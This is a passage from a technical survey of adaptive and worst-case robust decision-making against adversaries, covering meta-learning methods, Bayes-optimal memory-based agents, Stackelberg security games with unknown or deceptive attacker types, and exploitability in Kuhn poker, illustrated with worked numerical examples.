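A policy with one adjustable setting, t, shows what the loop does. Let the loss against a type be h/2 × (t − c)², where c is the best setting for that type and h determines how quickly the loss grows as t moves away from c. There are two equally likely types. The "flat" type has c = 0 and h = 1, and the "steep" type has c = 1 and h = 4.

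A gradient step of size 0.2 moves the policy 20% of the way to the best setting against the flat type and 80% of the way against the steep type. Because the loss is proportional to the squared distance, 64% of it remains against the flat type after one step and 4% against the steep type. For a starting setting t, the mean loss before the step is 0.25t² + (1 − t)², which is lowest at t = 0.8. The mean loss after the step is 0.16t² + 0.04(1 − t)², which is lowest at t = 0.2.

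The average-case start is close to the best setting for the steep type, because the same error causes a larger loss against that type. The meta-learned start is close to the best setting for the flat type, because a single step corrects most of the error against the steep type but little of the error against the flat one. Of the two worst-case starts, one equalises the losses against the two types before the step and the other equalises them after it.

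| Start | t | Mean loss, no step | Mean loss, one step | Largest loss, no step | Largest loss, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case, fixed | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.104 | 0.32 | 0.205 |
| Worst-case, fixed | 2/3 | 0.22 | 0.076 | 0.22 | 0.142 |
| Average-case, adaptive (meta-learned) | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.032 | 1.28 | 0.051 |
| Worst-case, adaptive | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.036 | 0.89 | 0.036 |

### When the step fails or comes late

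The meta-learned starting policy has the lowest mean loss after one adaptation step but the highest without it. If the adversary strikes before the defender has gathered any data, the mean loss is more than three times that of the average-case policy. A defender who misses the step more than about 14% of the time does better starting from the average-case policy and taking the same step when possible.

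A designer who expects such failures can include them in the objective. If there is a 10% chance that no step takes place, the best start is about 0.45, with a mean loss of 0.075, compared with 0.094 for the start at 0.2.

Collecting the data also takes time. Finn and colleagues used 20 trial runs of up to 100 time steps for a single gradient step in training, in one of their reinforcement-learning tests where a simulated point had to find an unknown goal. If the defender in the quadratic example had to play 20 rounds before adapting, it would lose 9 more in total with the meta-learned start than with the average-case start. After adapting, it would do better with the meta-learned start by 0.072 per round, so it would need another 125 rounds to catch up.

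In a large network, a good starting point for adaptation need not be a worse policy before adaptation. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) uses a variant of Finn and colleagues' test, in which a network learns to fit sine waves of varying height and phase from a handful of points. In this variant the phases cancel out, so the waves average to zero everywhere and the average-case policy is to predict zero. The meta-learned network also predicts roughly zero before it sees any data, but its internal features let it produce the right wave after a few gradient steps. Many settings of a network give the same predictions, and some are much easier to adapt than others. The quadratic example has only one setting for each policy, so it exaggerates the conflict.

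Ordinary pretraining does not reliably find starting weights that adapt well. In some of Finn and colleagues' tests with simulated walking robots, a policy pretrained on all the tasks and then fine-tuned did worse than one trained from random weights.

### What first-order methods leave out

The fourth step of the loop requires the effect of a small change in the start on the loss after adaptation. Such a change has two effects, because it moves the point from which the gradient step begins and also changes the gradient itself. For one setting, the chain rule gives

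(1 − γU″(t)) × U′(t − γU′(t)),

where U is the loss against one type, γ is the step size, and the primes denote first and second derivatives. With many settings, the second derivative becomes a matrix called the Hessian, and working with it requires an extra pass through the network. First-order MAML replaces the factor in the first bracket with one. It still evaluates the gradient at the adapted policy, but it treats the adapting step as a constant shift.

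In the quadratic example, the omitted factor is 0.8 for the flat type and 0.2 for the steep one, so dropping it gives the steep type too much influence. First-order MAML settles at t = 0.5 instead of 0.2. This raises the mean loss after one step from 0.032 to 0.05, but lowers the mean loss without a step from 0.65 to 0.31.

In practice the omission often matters much less. When Finn and colleagues tested both versions on sorting images into five new categories, with one example per category, full MAML was right 48.7% of the time and the first-order version 48.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. With five examples, both scored about 63.1%. Leaving out the extra pass made the network computation about a third faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that the networks are close to linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives small. Ge and colleagues also drop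 the Hessian term when they train their threshold policy. Their step size is only 0.005, so the missing factor is close to one unless the objective curves very sharply.

Reptile, a method from Nichol and colleagues, samples a type, takes k gradient steps on it, and moves the starting point part of the way towards the result. It needs neither second derivatives nor separate evaluation data. With k = 1, it is exactly average-case training, because the average of the single steps follows the gradient of the average loss. With more steps, the two methods give different results. In the quadratic example, Reptile settles at 0.8 for k = 1, at about 0.73 for k = 2, and, for very large k, close to 0.5, the midpoint between the two types' best settings.

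Nichol and colleagues show that, for small steps, full MAML, first-order MAML and two-step Reptile all combine the same two tendencies. The first moves the start towards the average-case policy, and the second moves it towards starts from which a gradient step on one sample of data also improves performance on another sample from the same task. Relative to the first tendency, the second is strongest in full MAML, half as strong in first-order MAML and a quarter as strong in two-step Reptile. The starts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.73 follow that order, even though a step that closes 80% of a distance is not small.

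The midpoint is also useful in repeated games. *Meta-Learning in Games* (Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2023) studies players who face a series of games and start each new one from the average of the strategies that would have been best in earlier games. If the equilibria of all the games fit into a region whose squared width is a tenth of that of the whole strategy space, then after many games the number of rounds guaranteed to be enough to get close to equilibrium falls at least tenfold. If the games have nothing in common, the players keep the guarantees already known for single games. But the guarantee about reaching equilibrium assumes that both sides learn in this way, which an attacker may not do.

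### Raising the weight of the hardest types

To train an adaptive policy for the worst case, Collins and colleagues start by weighting all adversary types equally. In each round, they sample some types, adapt the policy to each, and measure the loss after adaptation. They then update the starting policy to lower the weighted loss (descent) and raise each sampled type's weight in proportion to its loss after adaptation (ascent). Finally, they adjust the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one.

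In the quadratic example, starting from t = 0.2 gives an adapted loss of 0.0128 against the flat type and 0.0512 against the steep one. An ascent step of size one changes the weights from 0.5 each to 0.481 on the flat type and 0.519 on the steep one. The start then shifts towards the steep type's best setting, which narrows the gap between the losses. The process balances at t = 1/3, with weights of 1/3 on the flat type and 2/3 on the steep one, where both adapted losses are about 0.036. The largest adapted loss is then 31% lower than at the meta-learned start, and the mean is 11% higher.

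The final weights are the least favourable prior for a policy that can take one adaptation step. They depend on both how damaging each type is and how well the policy adapts. For a fixed policy in the same example, the least favourable prior puts a weight of 2/3 on the flat type, because without adaptation the steep type's higher curvature pulls the starting point towards the steep type. A list of dangerous adversaries drawn up for a fixed defence may therefore be wrong for an adaptive one.

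Only t = 1/3 is optimal under the final weights here, so optimising against the least favourable prior cannot produce a policy with a bad worst case, as it can in the visitor table. Collins and colleagues' guarantees are weaker for harder problems. If the adapted losses are convex (bowl-shaped) in the start, they prove that the average of the starts visited in training approaches the minimax solution, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Neural networks rarely meet that condition, and for them they prove only that training finds a start where the weighted loss is nearly level and the weights are nearly the worst possible for that start.

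Collins and colleagues also suggest grouping many similar problems into a few tasks to keep the calculation manageable. Because the method averages the losses within each task, a rare but dangerous attacker grouped with mostly harmless ones can still have almost no influence.

If attackers respond to the defence, the training loop must also compute their responses, as in the meta-Stackelberg game of Li and colleagues.

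### Networks that adapt through memory

In memory-based meta-learning, the network's weights stay fixed during use and only its memory changes. At each step, the network uses the latest observation and its previous memory to produce an action and a new memory. Training again samples a type, clears the memory, runs an episode and adjusts the weights to lower the average total loss per episode. The network never receives the type's label, so it can lower its loss only by using the history. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can do the same by processing the history itself at each step, as some poker agents do.

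Ortega and colleagues explain why this training should produce a Bayesian policy even though nobody programs Bayes's rule into it. Take 1,000 simulated visitors, of whom 200 are professionals and the rest opportunists. On average, 120 of the professionals and 80 of the opportunists try the side door. Professionals then make up 60% of the 200 training episodes with an attempt on the door, which is the posterior probability. The best response to those episodes is a heavy check, and training that minimises the average loss will produce that response if the network is flexible enough and the training succeeds. The same holds for longer histories.

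The policy's memory needs to keep only what matters for future decisions. If every bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the chance of heads is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two, so a network needs to track only those two counts. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses, and its memory states formed a grid resembling that of the possible counts. An adversary whose behaviour depends on the order of events can be far harder to track, because twenty tosses have 21 possible totals of heads but more than a million possible orders.

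*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal policies, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

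The researchers also compared the memory states of the trained networks with those of the Bayesian calculation. They trained a second network to translate one agent's states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. The Bayesian calculation could closely reproduce the trained networks' outputs. The match was looser in the other direction, and the researchers suspect that the networks keep details that the Bayesian calculation discards, such as the order of the tosses.

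This is strong evidence for small problems. The networks had 32 or 256 units per layer and trained on episodes of 20 steps, and the tasks, which used coins and slot machines, had no adversary trying to mislead the network. Mikulik and colleagues say the result requires a network that can represent the optimal policy and training that reaches it. Researchers can rarely run the same test on the much larger models of 2026, or with realistic attackers, because they can't calculate the optimal policy to compare against.

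### The prior that training leaves behind

A network that approximates the Bayes-optimal policy does so for the mix of types in its training episodes. Suppose a developer trains the visitor policy on a simulator in which only 5% of visitors are professionals. After an attempt on the side door, the posterior probability that the visitor is a professional is 0.24, so the trained policy still checks lightly. If the true share is 20%, the right response is a heavy check. More training on the same simulator would not help, because the policy has already adapted correctly to the simulator's prior, which is wrong.

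Errors in the other direction can be harmless. Training on equal numbers of both types gives a posterior of about 0.86 after an attempt on the door and 0.31 otherwise, which leads to the same two actions as the true prior. The prior also matters less as evidence accumulates, provided the simulator reproduces each type's behaviour accurately.

Ortega and colleagues recognised that minimising an average can leave a policy "brittle under model uncertainty". One of their suggestions is to change the prior during training according to how well the policy performs, as descent-ascent does. The resulting network would still approximate a Bayesian policy, but for a prior that puts more weight on the types it handles badly.

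*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes agents meant to recognise unfamiliar situations and respond to them differently. A Bayes-optimal agent treats a guessed probability and a well-measured one alike, so it cannot show the preference for known odds in Ellsberg's urns. The paper's agents choose between two urns of ten marbles, where a green marble is worth 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0.

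The researchers first train 20 agents separately on urns with only these three colours. The agents learn to value familiar urns in the same way, but because they started from different random weights, their estimates differ for colours they have never seen. The researchers then freeze this ensemble and train another agent that receives only the average and spread of the 20 estimates for each choice, along with its own recent actions and rewards. This agent's training urns also contain blue marbles, which are new to the ensemble.

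In the test, the urns contained yellow marbles, which neither the ensemble nor the top agent had seen before. The more yellow marbles an urn held, the more the 20 estimates differed. The top agent tended to avoid urns with yellow marbles if blue marbles had carried a penalty in training, and tended to choose those urns if blue marbles had carried a reward. The same pattern appeared in a small grid world where the agent moves around and picks up marbles.

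They also trained agents to avoid variable outcomes even when the probabilities are known. During training, the environment lowered the probability of outcomes the agent valued highly and raised the probability of poor ones. To a first approximation, the agent then judges a choice by its average reward minus a multiple of the variance. An urn with five green and five red marbles has an average reward of 0 and a variance of 1. If the multiple is 1, this urn is worth −1, so the agent prefers an urn of white marbles, which is worth 0.

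The two-stage method could give a defender a default response to unfamiliar behaviour, such as a heavy check whenever the ensemble's estimates disagree. But the method does not provide a worst-case guarantee. Grau-Moya and colleagues' top agent is cautious only because the unfamiliar marbles in its training were harmful. It can detect a new type only if the ensemble disagrees about it, and a professional who behaves like an ordinary opportunist until the last moment would produce no disagreement.

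## Theory of what adaptation can and cannot guarantee

Suppose the same visitor comes ten times, and the defender learns the visitor's type for certain after the second visit. As in the two-type table, a light check loses 2 to an opportunist and 12 to a professional, and a heavy check loses 8 and 6 respectively. An adaptive policy has to choose the first two checks before the defender knows the type, but can use the check with the lower loss against that type on the other eight visits.

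| Policy | Total loss, opportunist | Total loss, professional | Mean at prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average-case | 20 | 120 | 40 |
| Fixed minimax | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Adaptive average-case | 20 | 72 | 30.4 |
| Adaptive worst-case | 32 | 60 | 37.6 |
| Type known from the start | 20 | 60 | 28 |

The two adaptive policies differ only on the first two visits, when the average-case policy checks lightly and the worst-case policy checks heavily. The worst-case policy doesn't need to randomise, because two needless heavy checks raise its loss against an opportunist to 32, still well below 60.

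Switching from the average-case to the worst-case criterion raises the defender's mean loss by 30 if the policy is fixed, but by only 7.2 if it is adaptive. The adaptive worst-case policy even has a lower mean loss than the fixed average-case policy, and this improvement comes entirely from adaptation.

The worst-case guarantee hardly depends on how soon the defender learns the type. If the defender checks heavily for six visits before learning the type, the losses are 56 and 60, so the guarantee is still 60. Learning the type after seven visits raises the guarantee to about 61. The adaptive average-case policy loses 1.2 more on average for every visit of delay.

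### A professional who passes as an opportunist

These figures hold only if the defender identifies the type correctly. Suppose that a professional passes as an opportunist with probability e, while opportunists never pass as professionals. When a professional does pass as an opportunist, the adaptive worst-case policy loses 6 on each of the first two visits and 12 on each of the remaining eight, or 108 in total. Its expected loss against a professional is then 60(1 − e) + 108e = 60 + 48e. If e is above 10/48, or about 0.21, this loss exceeds 70 and the fixed minimax policy has the better guarantee.

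That threshold applies to a defender who believes every identification. A defender who knows e can keep making some heavy checks on visitors who look like opportunists. If a share r of the last eight checks is heavy, the losses are 32 + 48r against an opportunist and 60 + 48e(1 − r) against a professional. Setting these equal gives a guarantee of (60 + 80e)/(1 + e). At e = 0.21 this is about 63.5, with roughly two-thirds of the later checks heavy. It reaches 70 only at e = 1, where identification is uninformative. An adaptive policy designed for the deception can never have a worse guarantee than the fixed one, because the defender can always choose to ignore the evidence.

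An average-case defender with a prior of 0.2 can trust the identification. A visitor who looks like an opportunist is never more than 20% likely to be a professional, so a light check is the right choice for any value of e. The mean loss is 30.4 + 9.6e, which is at most 40, the loss under the fixed average-case policy.

In practice, the defender rarely knows e. The disguise in this example also has no downside for the professional, so a professional who can use it always will.

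### How far to trust a belief about the type

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) analyses a player who has a belief about the opponent's type but does not know how accurate it is. The paper measures a strategy by its missed opportunity, which is its largest regret when the belief is correct, and its risk, which is its largest regret when the belief may be wrong by any amount.

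They derive the tradeoff between missed opportunity and risk for matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails and the first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the first player believes that the opponent always plays tails, and plays heads with probability x. If the belief is right, the player earns 1 − 2x out of a possible 1, a regret of 2x. If the opponent always plays heads instead, the player earns 2x − 1, a regret of 2 − 2x. The two regrets add up to 2 for any x, so no strategy can have a missed opportunity and a risk that sum to less than 2.

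The player can reach this limit by playing the best response to the belief with probability λ and tossing a fair coin otherwise. The missed opportunity is 1 − λ and the risk is 1 + λ, so any reduction in missed opportunity adds the same amount to the risk. Full trust in the belief (λ = 1) gives a missed opportunity of 0 and a risk of 2, while no trust (λ = 0) gives 1 for both.

The visitor table has a similar frontier for a single visit. Suppose a defender believes the visitor is an opportunist and checks heavily with probability q. The regret is 6q if the belief is right and 6 − 6q if it is wrong, so the sum is at least 6. Blending the best response with the minimax-regret mix of 1/2 keeps the sum at 6. Blending it with the minimax mix of 5/6 can raise the sum to 10, because the missed opportunity and the risk are both 5 when the defender puts no trust in the belief. The choice of safe policy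 makes no difference in matching pennies, where the two mixes are the same.

For general games with one decision, Li and colleagues blend the best response with the minimax strategy. They prove that the blend's missed opportunity is at most (1 − λ)(μ − ν) and its risk is at most (1 − λ)(μ − ν) + λμη. Here μ is an upper bound on the size of the expected payoff, ν is a lower bound on what the player could earn against the least favourable type if they knew it, and η is the largest distance between two types' action probabilities, which cannot exceed 2. They also prove that for some game, every strategy that misses at most (1 − λ)(μ − ν) has a risk of at least (κμ − ν)(1 + λ), where κ measures how varied the types are and approaches 1 as the set of types becomes richer.

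The upper and lower bounds match when the game is fair and the opponent may use any random mix. For payoffs no larger than α, the two quantities they bound are then (1 − λ)α and (1 + λ)α, which sum to 2α. In other games the bounds differ. For example, adding 0.2 to every payoff in matching pennies changes no regret, so the risk of full trust remains 2, but the upper bound rises to 2.4. Simulation results for this modified game followed the lower bound. Some games have no tradeoff because one action is best against every type.

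The paper also covers games that continue over many rounds and move between states. In each state, the player blends the payoffs expected against the believed type with those expected against the safe case, and picks the best action for the blend. The guarantee for these games is far weaker. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before and the value of the game is zero, the bound on missed opportunity without any trust is 411 times the largest payoff in a single round. The total discounted payoffs of two policies can never differ by more than 20 times that payoff, so every policy meets the bound.

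Small errors about the type should do less damage than large ones. Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, make this precise for an assistant that infers the type of a user, who is a partner and not an adversary. If the assistant plays the best response to a type within distance ε of the true one, its total reward falls short of the best possible by at most

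εαr/(1 − γ) + I√(2βε) r/(1 − γ)².

Here r is the largest reward in one round, and γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. α and β measure how quickly rewards and behaviour change with the type, and I, between 0 and 1, is the user's influence on what happens next. If γ is 0.9 and both β and I are 1, the bound is smaller than the largest possible total reward only if the error is below 0.005. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a fixed policy can do arbitrarily worse than the best response to the user's type, so not inferring the type has no general guarantee either.

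### The poaching simulation

Li and colleagues also tested their blend in a simulated game between a ranger and a poacher. They took the elephants' positions from tracking data on 32 animals in Zimbabwe's Hwange National Park from 2009 to 2017. They divided the area into nine squares and the data into 16 rainy and dry seasons. In each round, the ranger and the poacher each choose a square. If they choose the same one, the ranger gains the number of elephants there and the poacher loses 2. Otherwise, the ranger loses, and the poacher gains, the number of elephants in the poacher's square.

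The simulated poacher was one of six types. The first went to the square with the most elephants, the second went to the square with the second most, the third played the minimax strategy, and the fourth chose at random. The fifth switched to its minimax strategy if the ranger had guarded the busiest square more than half the time, and the sixth was a neural network evolved through repeated play.

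In one season, ten elephants are in one square, five are in another and none are elsewhere. A ranger who guards each occupied square half the time averages 0, whichever of the two the poacher chooses. A ranger who guards only the busier square, trusting a belief that the poacher will go there, gains 10 if the belief is right and loses 5 if the poacher goes to the other one. A ranger who trusts the opposite belief and guards only the other square gains 5 if it is right and loses 10 if the poacher goes to the busier one.

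The researchers varied the ranger's trust from none to full and found this kind of tradeoff across the six types. The elephant positions were real, but the poachers followed programmed rules and the elephants did not react to either player. The test is therefore better evidence that the tradeoff exists than that any particular level of trust would work against real poachers.

### Learning against a stream of attackers

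A security agency usually faces many attackers rather than the same one repeatedly. In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) let an adversary choose each round's attacker from k known types. Each round is a Stackelberg game in which the defender commits to a randomized way of protecting n targets, and the attacker then chooses one to attack.

This work measures regret against a different benchmark, the single mix that would have done best over the whole sequence rather than the best response to each attacker. If half the visitors in the two-type table are professionals, the best fixed policy loses 7 per visit, while a defender who knew every type in advance would lose 4. A no-regret algorithm, whose average regret falls towards zero, is guaranteed only to approach a loss of 7 per visit.

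The defender's payoff can jump when a slight change in the mix makes an attacker switch targets. Balcan and colleagues therefore divide the possible mixes into regions where each attacker type keeps the same target. Within a region the payoff changes linearly, so the best mix lies at a corner or arbitrarily close to one. The defender then needs to consider only a finite list of mixes, and a standard learning algorithm can shift weight towards those that would have done well so far.

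If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, the total regret over T rounds is at most a constant times √(Tn²k log(nk)). With a hundred times as many rounds, this bound grows tenfold, so the bound on average regret per round falls to a tenth. If the defender sees only which target was attacked, the bound on total regret grows as T^(2/3), so the bound on the average falls more slowly.

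The learning algorithm has to randomise. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives a sequence of attacker types and intensities for which a defender who relies only on past frequencies has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the visitor table, suppose the defender checks heavily when more than half of past visitors were professionals and lightly otherwise. An adversary who knows this sends a professional when the check will be light and an opportunist when it will be heavy. The types alternate, and the defender loses 12 and 8 in turn, an average of 10 per visit. Any fixed policy would have averaged 7 on the same sequence.

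One remedy is to add random, invented observations to the record and then choose the best mix for the altered record. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) applies this method to the game of Balcan and colleagues and obtains an average regret of 2√(k/T), which does not depend on the number of targets. With five types and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average regret is at most 0.1 after 2,000 rounds. With ten targets and its constant set to one, the older formula guarantees this only after almost 200,000 rounds. Finding the best mix for a given record is still computationally hard in general. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) combines the perturbation with a specialised solver for this step.

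Experience with earlier games can speed up learning. Harris and colleagues consider a series of security games that share a known set of attacker types, where the defender learns after each round which type it faced. Their algorithm uses earlier games to choose its starting weights and learning rates. After many games, the average regret per game depends on the entropy of the best mixes, which measures how widely they are spread over the list of candidates. If the same few mixes keep proving best, the entropy is low, even if those mixes are very different from one another.

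Suppose only two of ten types ever appear, and they care about only three of 20 targets. Ignoring constants, the bound is then about 30 times lower than for a defender who starts each game afresh, and the algorithm works without being told which types and targets matter. But the bound has another term that disappears only as the number of games grows. That term depends on the number of candidate mixes, which rises exponentially with the number of targets, so the benefit may take very many games to appear.

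Guaranteeing low regret requires a limit on the number of possible types. Balcan and colleagues prove that if there are many types compared with the number of rounds, T, regret can grow in proportion to T even when the defender learns every attacker's type.

### Several followers at once

A leader may also face several followers in each round. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the leader knows each type's payoffs but not how common the types are. The followers' types are drawn anew each round from the same distribution, and no follower's payoff depends on what the other followers do.

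Ten followers with three types each can form 59,049 combinations, too many to estimate one by one, but the leader needs only the average payoff of each mix of its actions. A record of past types provably gives a good estimate of this payoff for all mixes at once. When the leader learns the types after each round, its regret is therefore at most of order √(LT), up to logarithmic factors, where L is the number of the leader's actions. Adding followers has almost no effect on this bound.

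The algorithm plays the mix that would have done best against the types seen so far. An adversary could exploit this rule in the visitor example, but the rule is safe when chance selects the types. Whether a defender can rely on past frequencies therefore depends on whether chance or an adversary selects the next attacker.

The leader can still achieve regret of order √T when they see only the followers' actions. Because the leader knows the payoffs, they can work out the best-response regions in advance. All mixes in one region produce the same distribution of actions, so trying one gives information about the rest. The algorithm picks the region with the highest optimistic estimate of its payoff. The regret bound grows exponentially with the number of leader actions because the number of regions does. Personnat and colleagues give another method whose bound avoids this but grows exponentially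 with the number of followers.

### When the attackers' payoffs are unknown

A defender rarely knows what every possible attacker wants. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader (here, the defender) who knows neither the payoffs of the follower types nor their probabilities. The leader faces one follower per round, whose type is drawn afresh from a fixed distribution. Whether the leader can learn in a reasonable time depends on what the leader sees after each round.

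Their negative result concerns a leader who sees only the follower's action. The leader has three actions, so each mix of them corresponds to a point in a triangle. The follower has four actions and is equally likely to be any of three types. The leader earns 1 if the follower takes one particular action and 0 otherwise. Every type takes this winning action if the leader's mix lies inside a smaller triangle, whose location the leader doesn't know. Outside it, each type takes a different one of the other three actions. The leader then sees each losing action a third of the time for every mix outside the smaller triangle, so a loss gives no information about which mix to try next.

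The leader can only search. Dividing the sides of the large triangle into 1,024 equal parts gives 1,048,576 possible hiding places, and a mix placed where small triangles meet tests at most six of them. If the hiding place is random, a leader who searches in a fixed order has at least a 75% chance of earning nothing in about the first 43,700 rounds. Yao's minimax principle extends this to randomised searches, because each of them does at least as badly against some hiding place as the best fixed search does on average. The random hiding place has the same role as the least favourable prior in the visitor table.

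Halving the width of the small triangle adds only a few bits to the follower's payoffs but quadruples the number of hiding places. The regret can therefore grow exponentially in L, the number of bits needed to write the payoffs. Bollini and colleagues state the bound as a multiple of 2^(2L), which is about 2^64 for 32-bit numbers. Their proof divides L by an unspecified constant when it sets the size of the small triangle, so it establishes exponential growth but not that exact exponent.

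The result rules out learning within a practical number of rounds, but a leader with unlimited time would eventually find the triangle. The game is an extreme case because a near miss earns nothing and gives no information. Real attackers may reveal more, but a defender who wants a guarantee for every possible set of payoffs cannot rely on that.

The difficulty disappears if the leader learns the follower's type after each round. Outside the small triangle, the action of any one type depends on which side of it the mix lies, so the leader can compare that type's responses to different mixes and close in. The general algorithm repeats three steps, with a tolerance ε that it halves each time:

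1. Play any mix still under consideration for about 1/ε² rounds, and estimate the probability of each type to within ε.
2. For each type that has newly proved common enough to matter, find the regions where it prefers each action. Testing one mix means playing it until that type appears, which takes at most about 1/ε rounds.
3. Discard the mixes whose estimated payoff is clearly too low.

With K types, every remaining mix is within a constant multiple of Kε of the best. One pass lasts about 1/ε² rounds and adds regret of about Kε per round, or K/ε in total. The last pass accounts for most of the regret, and because T is then about 1/ε², the regret is of order √T. The full bound is K²√T, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that grows only with the square of log T. The number of bits affects only this second term, and no longer exponentially.

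No algorithm can improve on √T, since Personnat and colleagues prove a lower bound of that order even for known payoffs. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of leader actions, which is unavoidable even with a single type. The main practical obstacle may be feedback, because a defender can identify an attacker's type after an arrest or a thorough investigation, but many attacks lead to neither.

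### Attackers that imitate another type

The learning algorithms described so far treat an attacker's choices as honest evidence of what it wants. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) show how an attacker can exploit this in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*. In their example, a ranger guards one of two areas. The ranger gains 1 for catching a poacher in the first area and 0.99 in the second, and loses 1 for missing one in either. A poacher loses 1 if caught. In an unguarded area, a type B poacher gains 1, while a type A poacher gains 3 in the first area and 1/3 in the second. The two types are equally likely.

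Against a known type A, the ranger does best by guarding the first area three-quarters of the time. The poacher then averages 0 in either area and, by the usual convention, breaks the tie in the ranger's favour by choosing the first, which gives the ranger an average of 0.5. Against a known type B, the ranger does best with an even split, and both sides average 0. But a type A poacher can behave exactly like type B while the ranger is learning. The ranger then settles on the even split, which raises the poacher's average from 0 to 1 and lowers the ranger's from 0.5 to 0.

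This ranger has no regret by the measure Balcan and colleagues use, because the even split is the best mix against the behaviour the ranger has seen. The measure does not count losses caused by the disguise. A no-regret guarantee can therefore hold while an attacker steers the defender to a poor policy.

The ranger can avoid this problem by committing in advance to a menu that gives a mix for each apparent type and takes imitation into account. The ranger keeps both mixes but shifts the even split very slightly towards the first area, so that a true type B prefers the second. A type A poacher who wants to pass as type B must now attack the second area too, where it loses a third on average, so it does better to behave honestly. The ranger gives up only 0.005 against type B and averages 0.2475 over the two types, compared with 0 for the best fixed mix.

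In another of their examples, a leader facing deception does best by not adapting. Playing a different action against each apparent type earns almost nothing on average, because one type always pretends to be the other. Playing the same action against both types earns 0.5. The ratio of the second payoff to the first has no upper limit, because the first can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Gan and colleagues prove that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, in general no efficient algorithm can find a menu whose result is within any useful ratio of the best. An efficient solution exists if the leader may randomise over the mixes in the menu and makes honest behaviour the best choice for every type.

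A follower can deceive a learner in ways other than imitating a listed type. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) analyses which outcomes a follower can make the leader learn, and which of these gives the follower the highest true payoff. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) likewise treats the assumption that attackers are truthful as too optimistic. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study a long-lived agent that may accept a worse result now to mislead the learner and gain later. They reduce the learner's problem to a form of trial-and-error optimisation that tolerates distorted responses.

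### Attackers that change type

An attacker can also change its aims or hand over to another attacker. The main results differ in what they assume about such changes and about deception.

| Result | Payoffs or behaviour of the types | How the type can change | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Known | It stays the same | None, but the belief may be wrong |
| Balcan and colleagues | Known | An adversary chooses it each round | None within a round |
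| Harris and colleagues | Known | An adversary chooses it each round | None within a round |
| Personnat and colleagues | Known | Chance draws it each round | None |
| Bollini and colleagues | Unknown | Chance draws it each round | None |
| Gan and colleagues | Known | It stays the same | Imitation of another listed type |

Balcan and colleagues give the adversary the most freedom here, letting it switch types every round in whatever order does the most harm. In exchange, the defender's performance is guaranteed only relative to the best single mix. The total of 60 in the ten-visit example is lower than any fixed policy can guarantee, but it requires the type to stay the same after the defender identifies it.

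A defender who wrongly assumes that a visitor's type never changes can become overconfident. With the side-door rates used earlier (60% for professionals, 10% for opportunists), ten visits without an attempt lower the probability that the visitor is a professional from 0.2 to less than 0.0001. If a professional then takes over the opportunist's pass and makes attempts at the usual rate, the defender needs about 13 more visits before a heavy check looks better than a light one. Each light check in the meantime loses 6 more than necessary.

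If the defender allows for a 1% chance at every visit that a professional has taken over, the probability never falls below about 0.018, and the delay shortens to roughly five visits. However, the defender has to guess the 1% figure, and a professional who knows the rule can try the door less often after taking over.

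## Exact measurements of gain and exposure in poker

In two-player poker, researchers can calculate how much a player gains by trusting a correct belief about an opponent and how much the player could lose if the belief is wrong. The game is zero-sum, and its value is zero when the players alternate seats, so an equilibrium strategy, which is the worst-case robust policy, at least breaks even on average against any opponent. For a player who is certain of a model of the opponent, the average-case policy is the best response to that model. In small variants, a computer can go through every deal and betting sequence to calculate, without sampling error, a strategy's average winnings against a known opponent and its exploitability, which is its average loss against a best-responding opponent.

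### A three-card game

Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and a player may bet one more chip in a single round of betting. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses a "maniac" as one of its test opponents. The maniac bets with every jack and king, checks with every queen and never folds a queen to a bet. An equilibrium strategy wins nothing from the maniac on average, while the best response wins 0.25 chips a hand.

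One equilibrium strategy calls a bet with a queen one time in three, and bluffs with a jack one time in three when it acts second and the opponent checks. Against the maniac, calling with every queen gains 0.222 chips a hand, because half the bets a queen faces are bluffs, compared with a quarter in equilibrium. No longer bluffing with a jack gains another 0.028, because the maniac never folds a queen.

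Both changes expose the player to exploitation. An opponent who knows that the player always calls with a queen can win 0.111 chips a hand by betting with kings but never bluffing. If the player also never bluffs, the opponent can safely fold queens to a bet and win 0.167 chips a hand.

| Strategy | Won from the maniac | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Call with every queen | 0.222 | 0.111 |
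| Best response | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Best response in two hands out of three, otherwise equilibrium | 0.167 | 0.111 |

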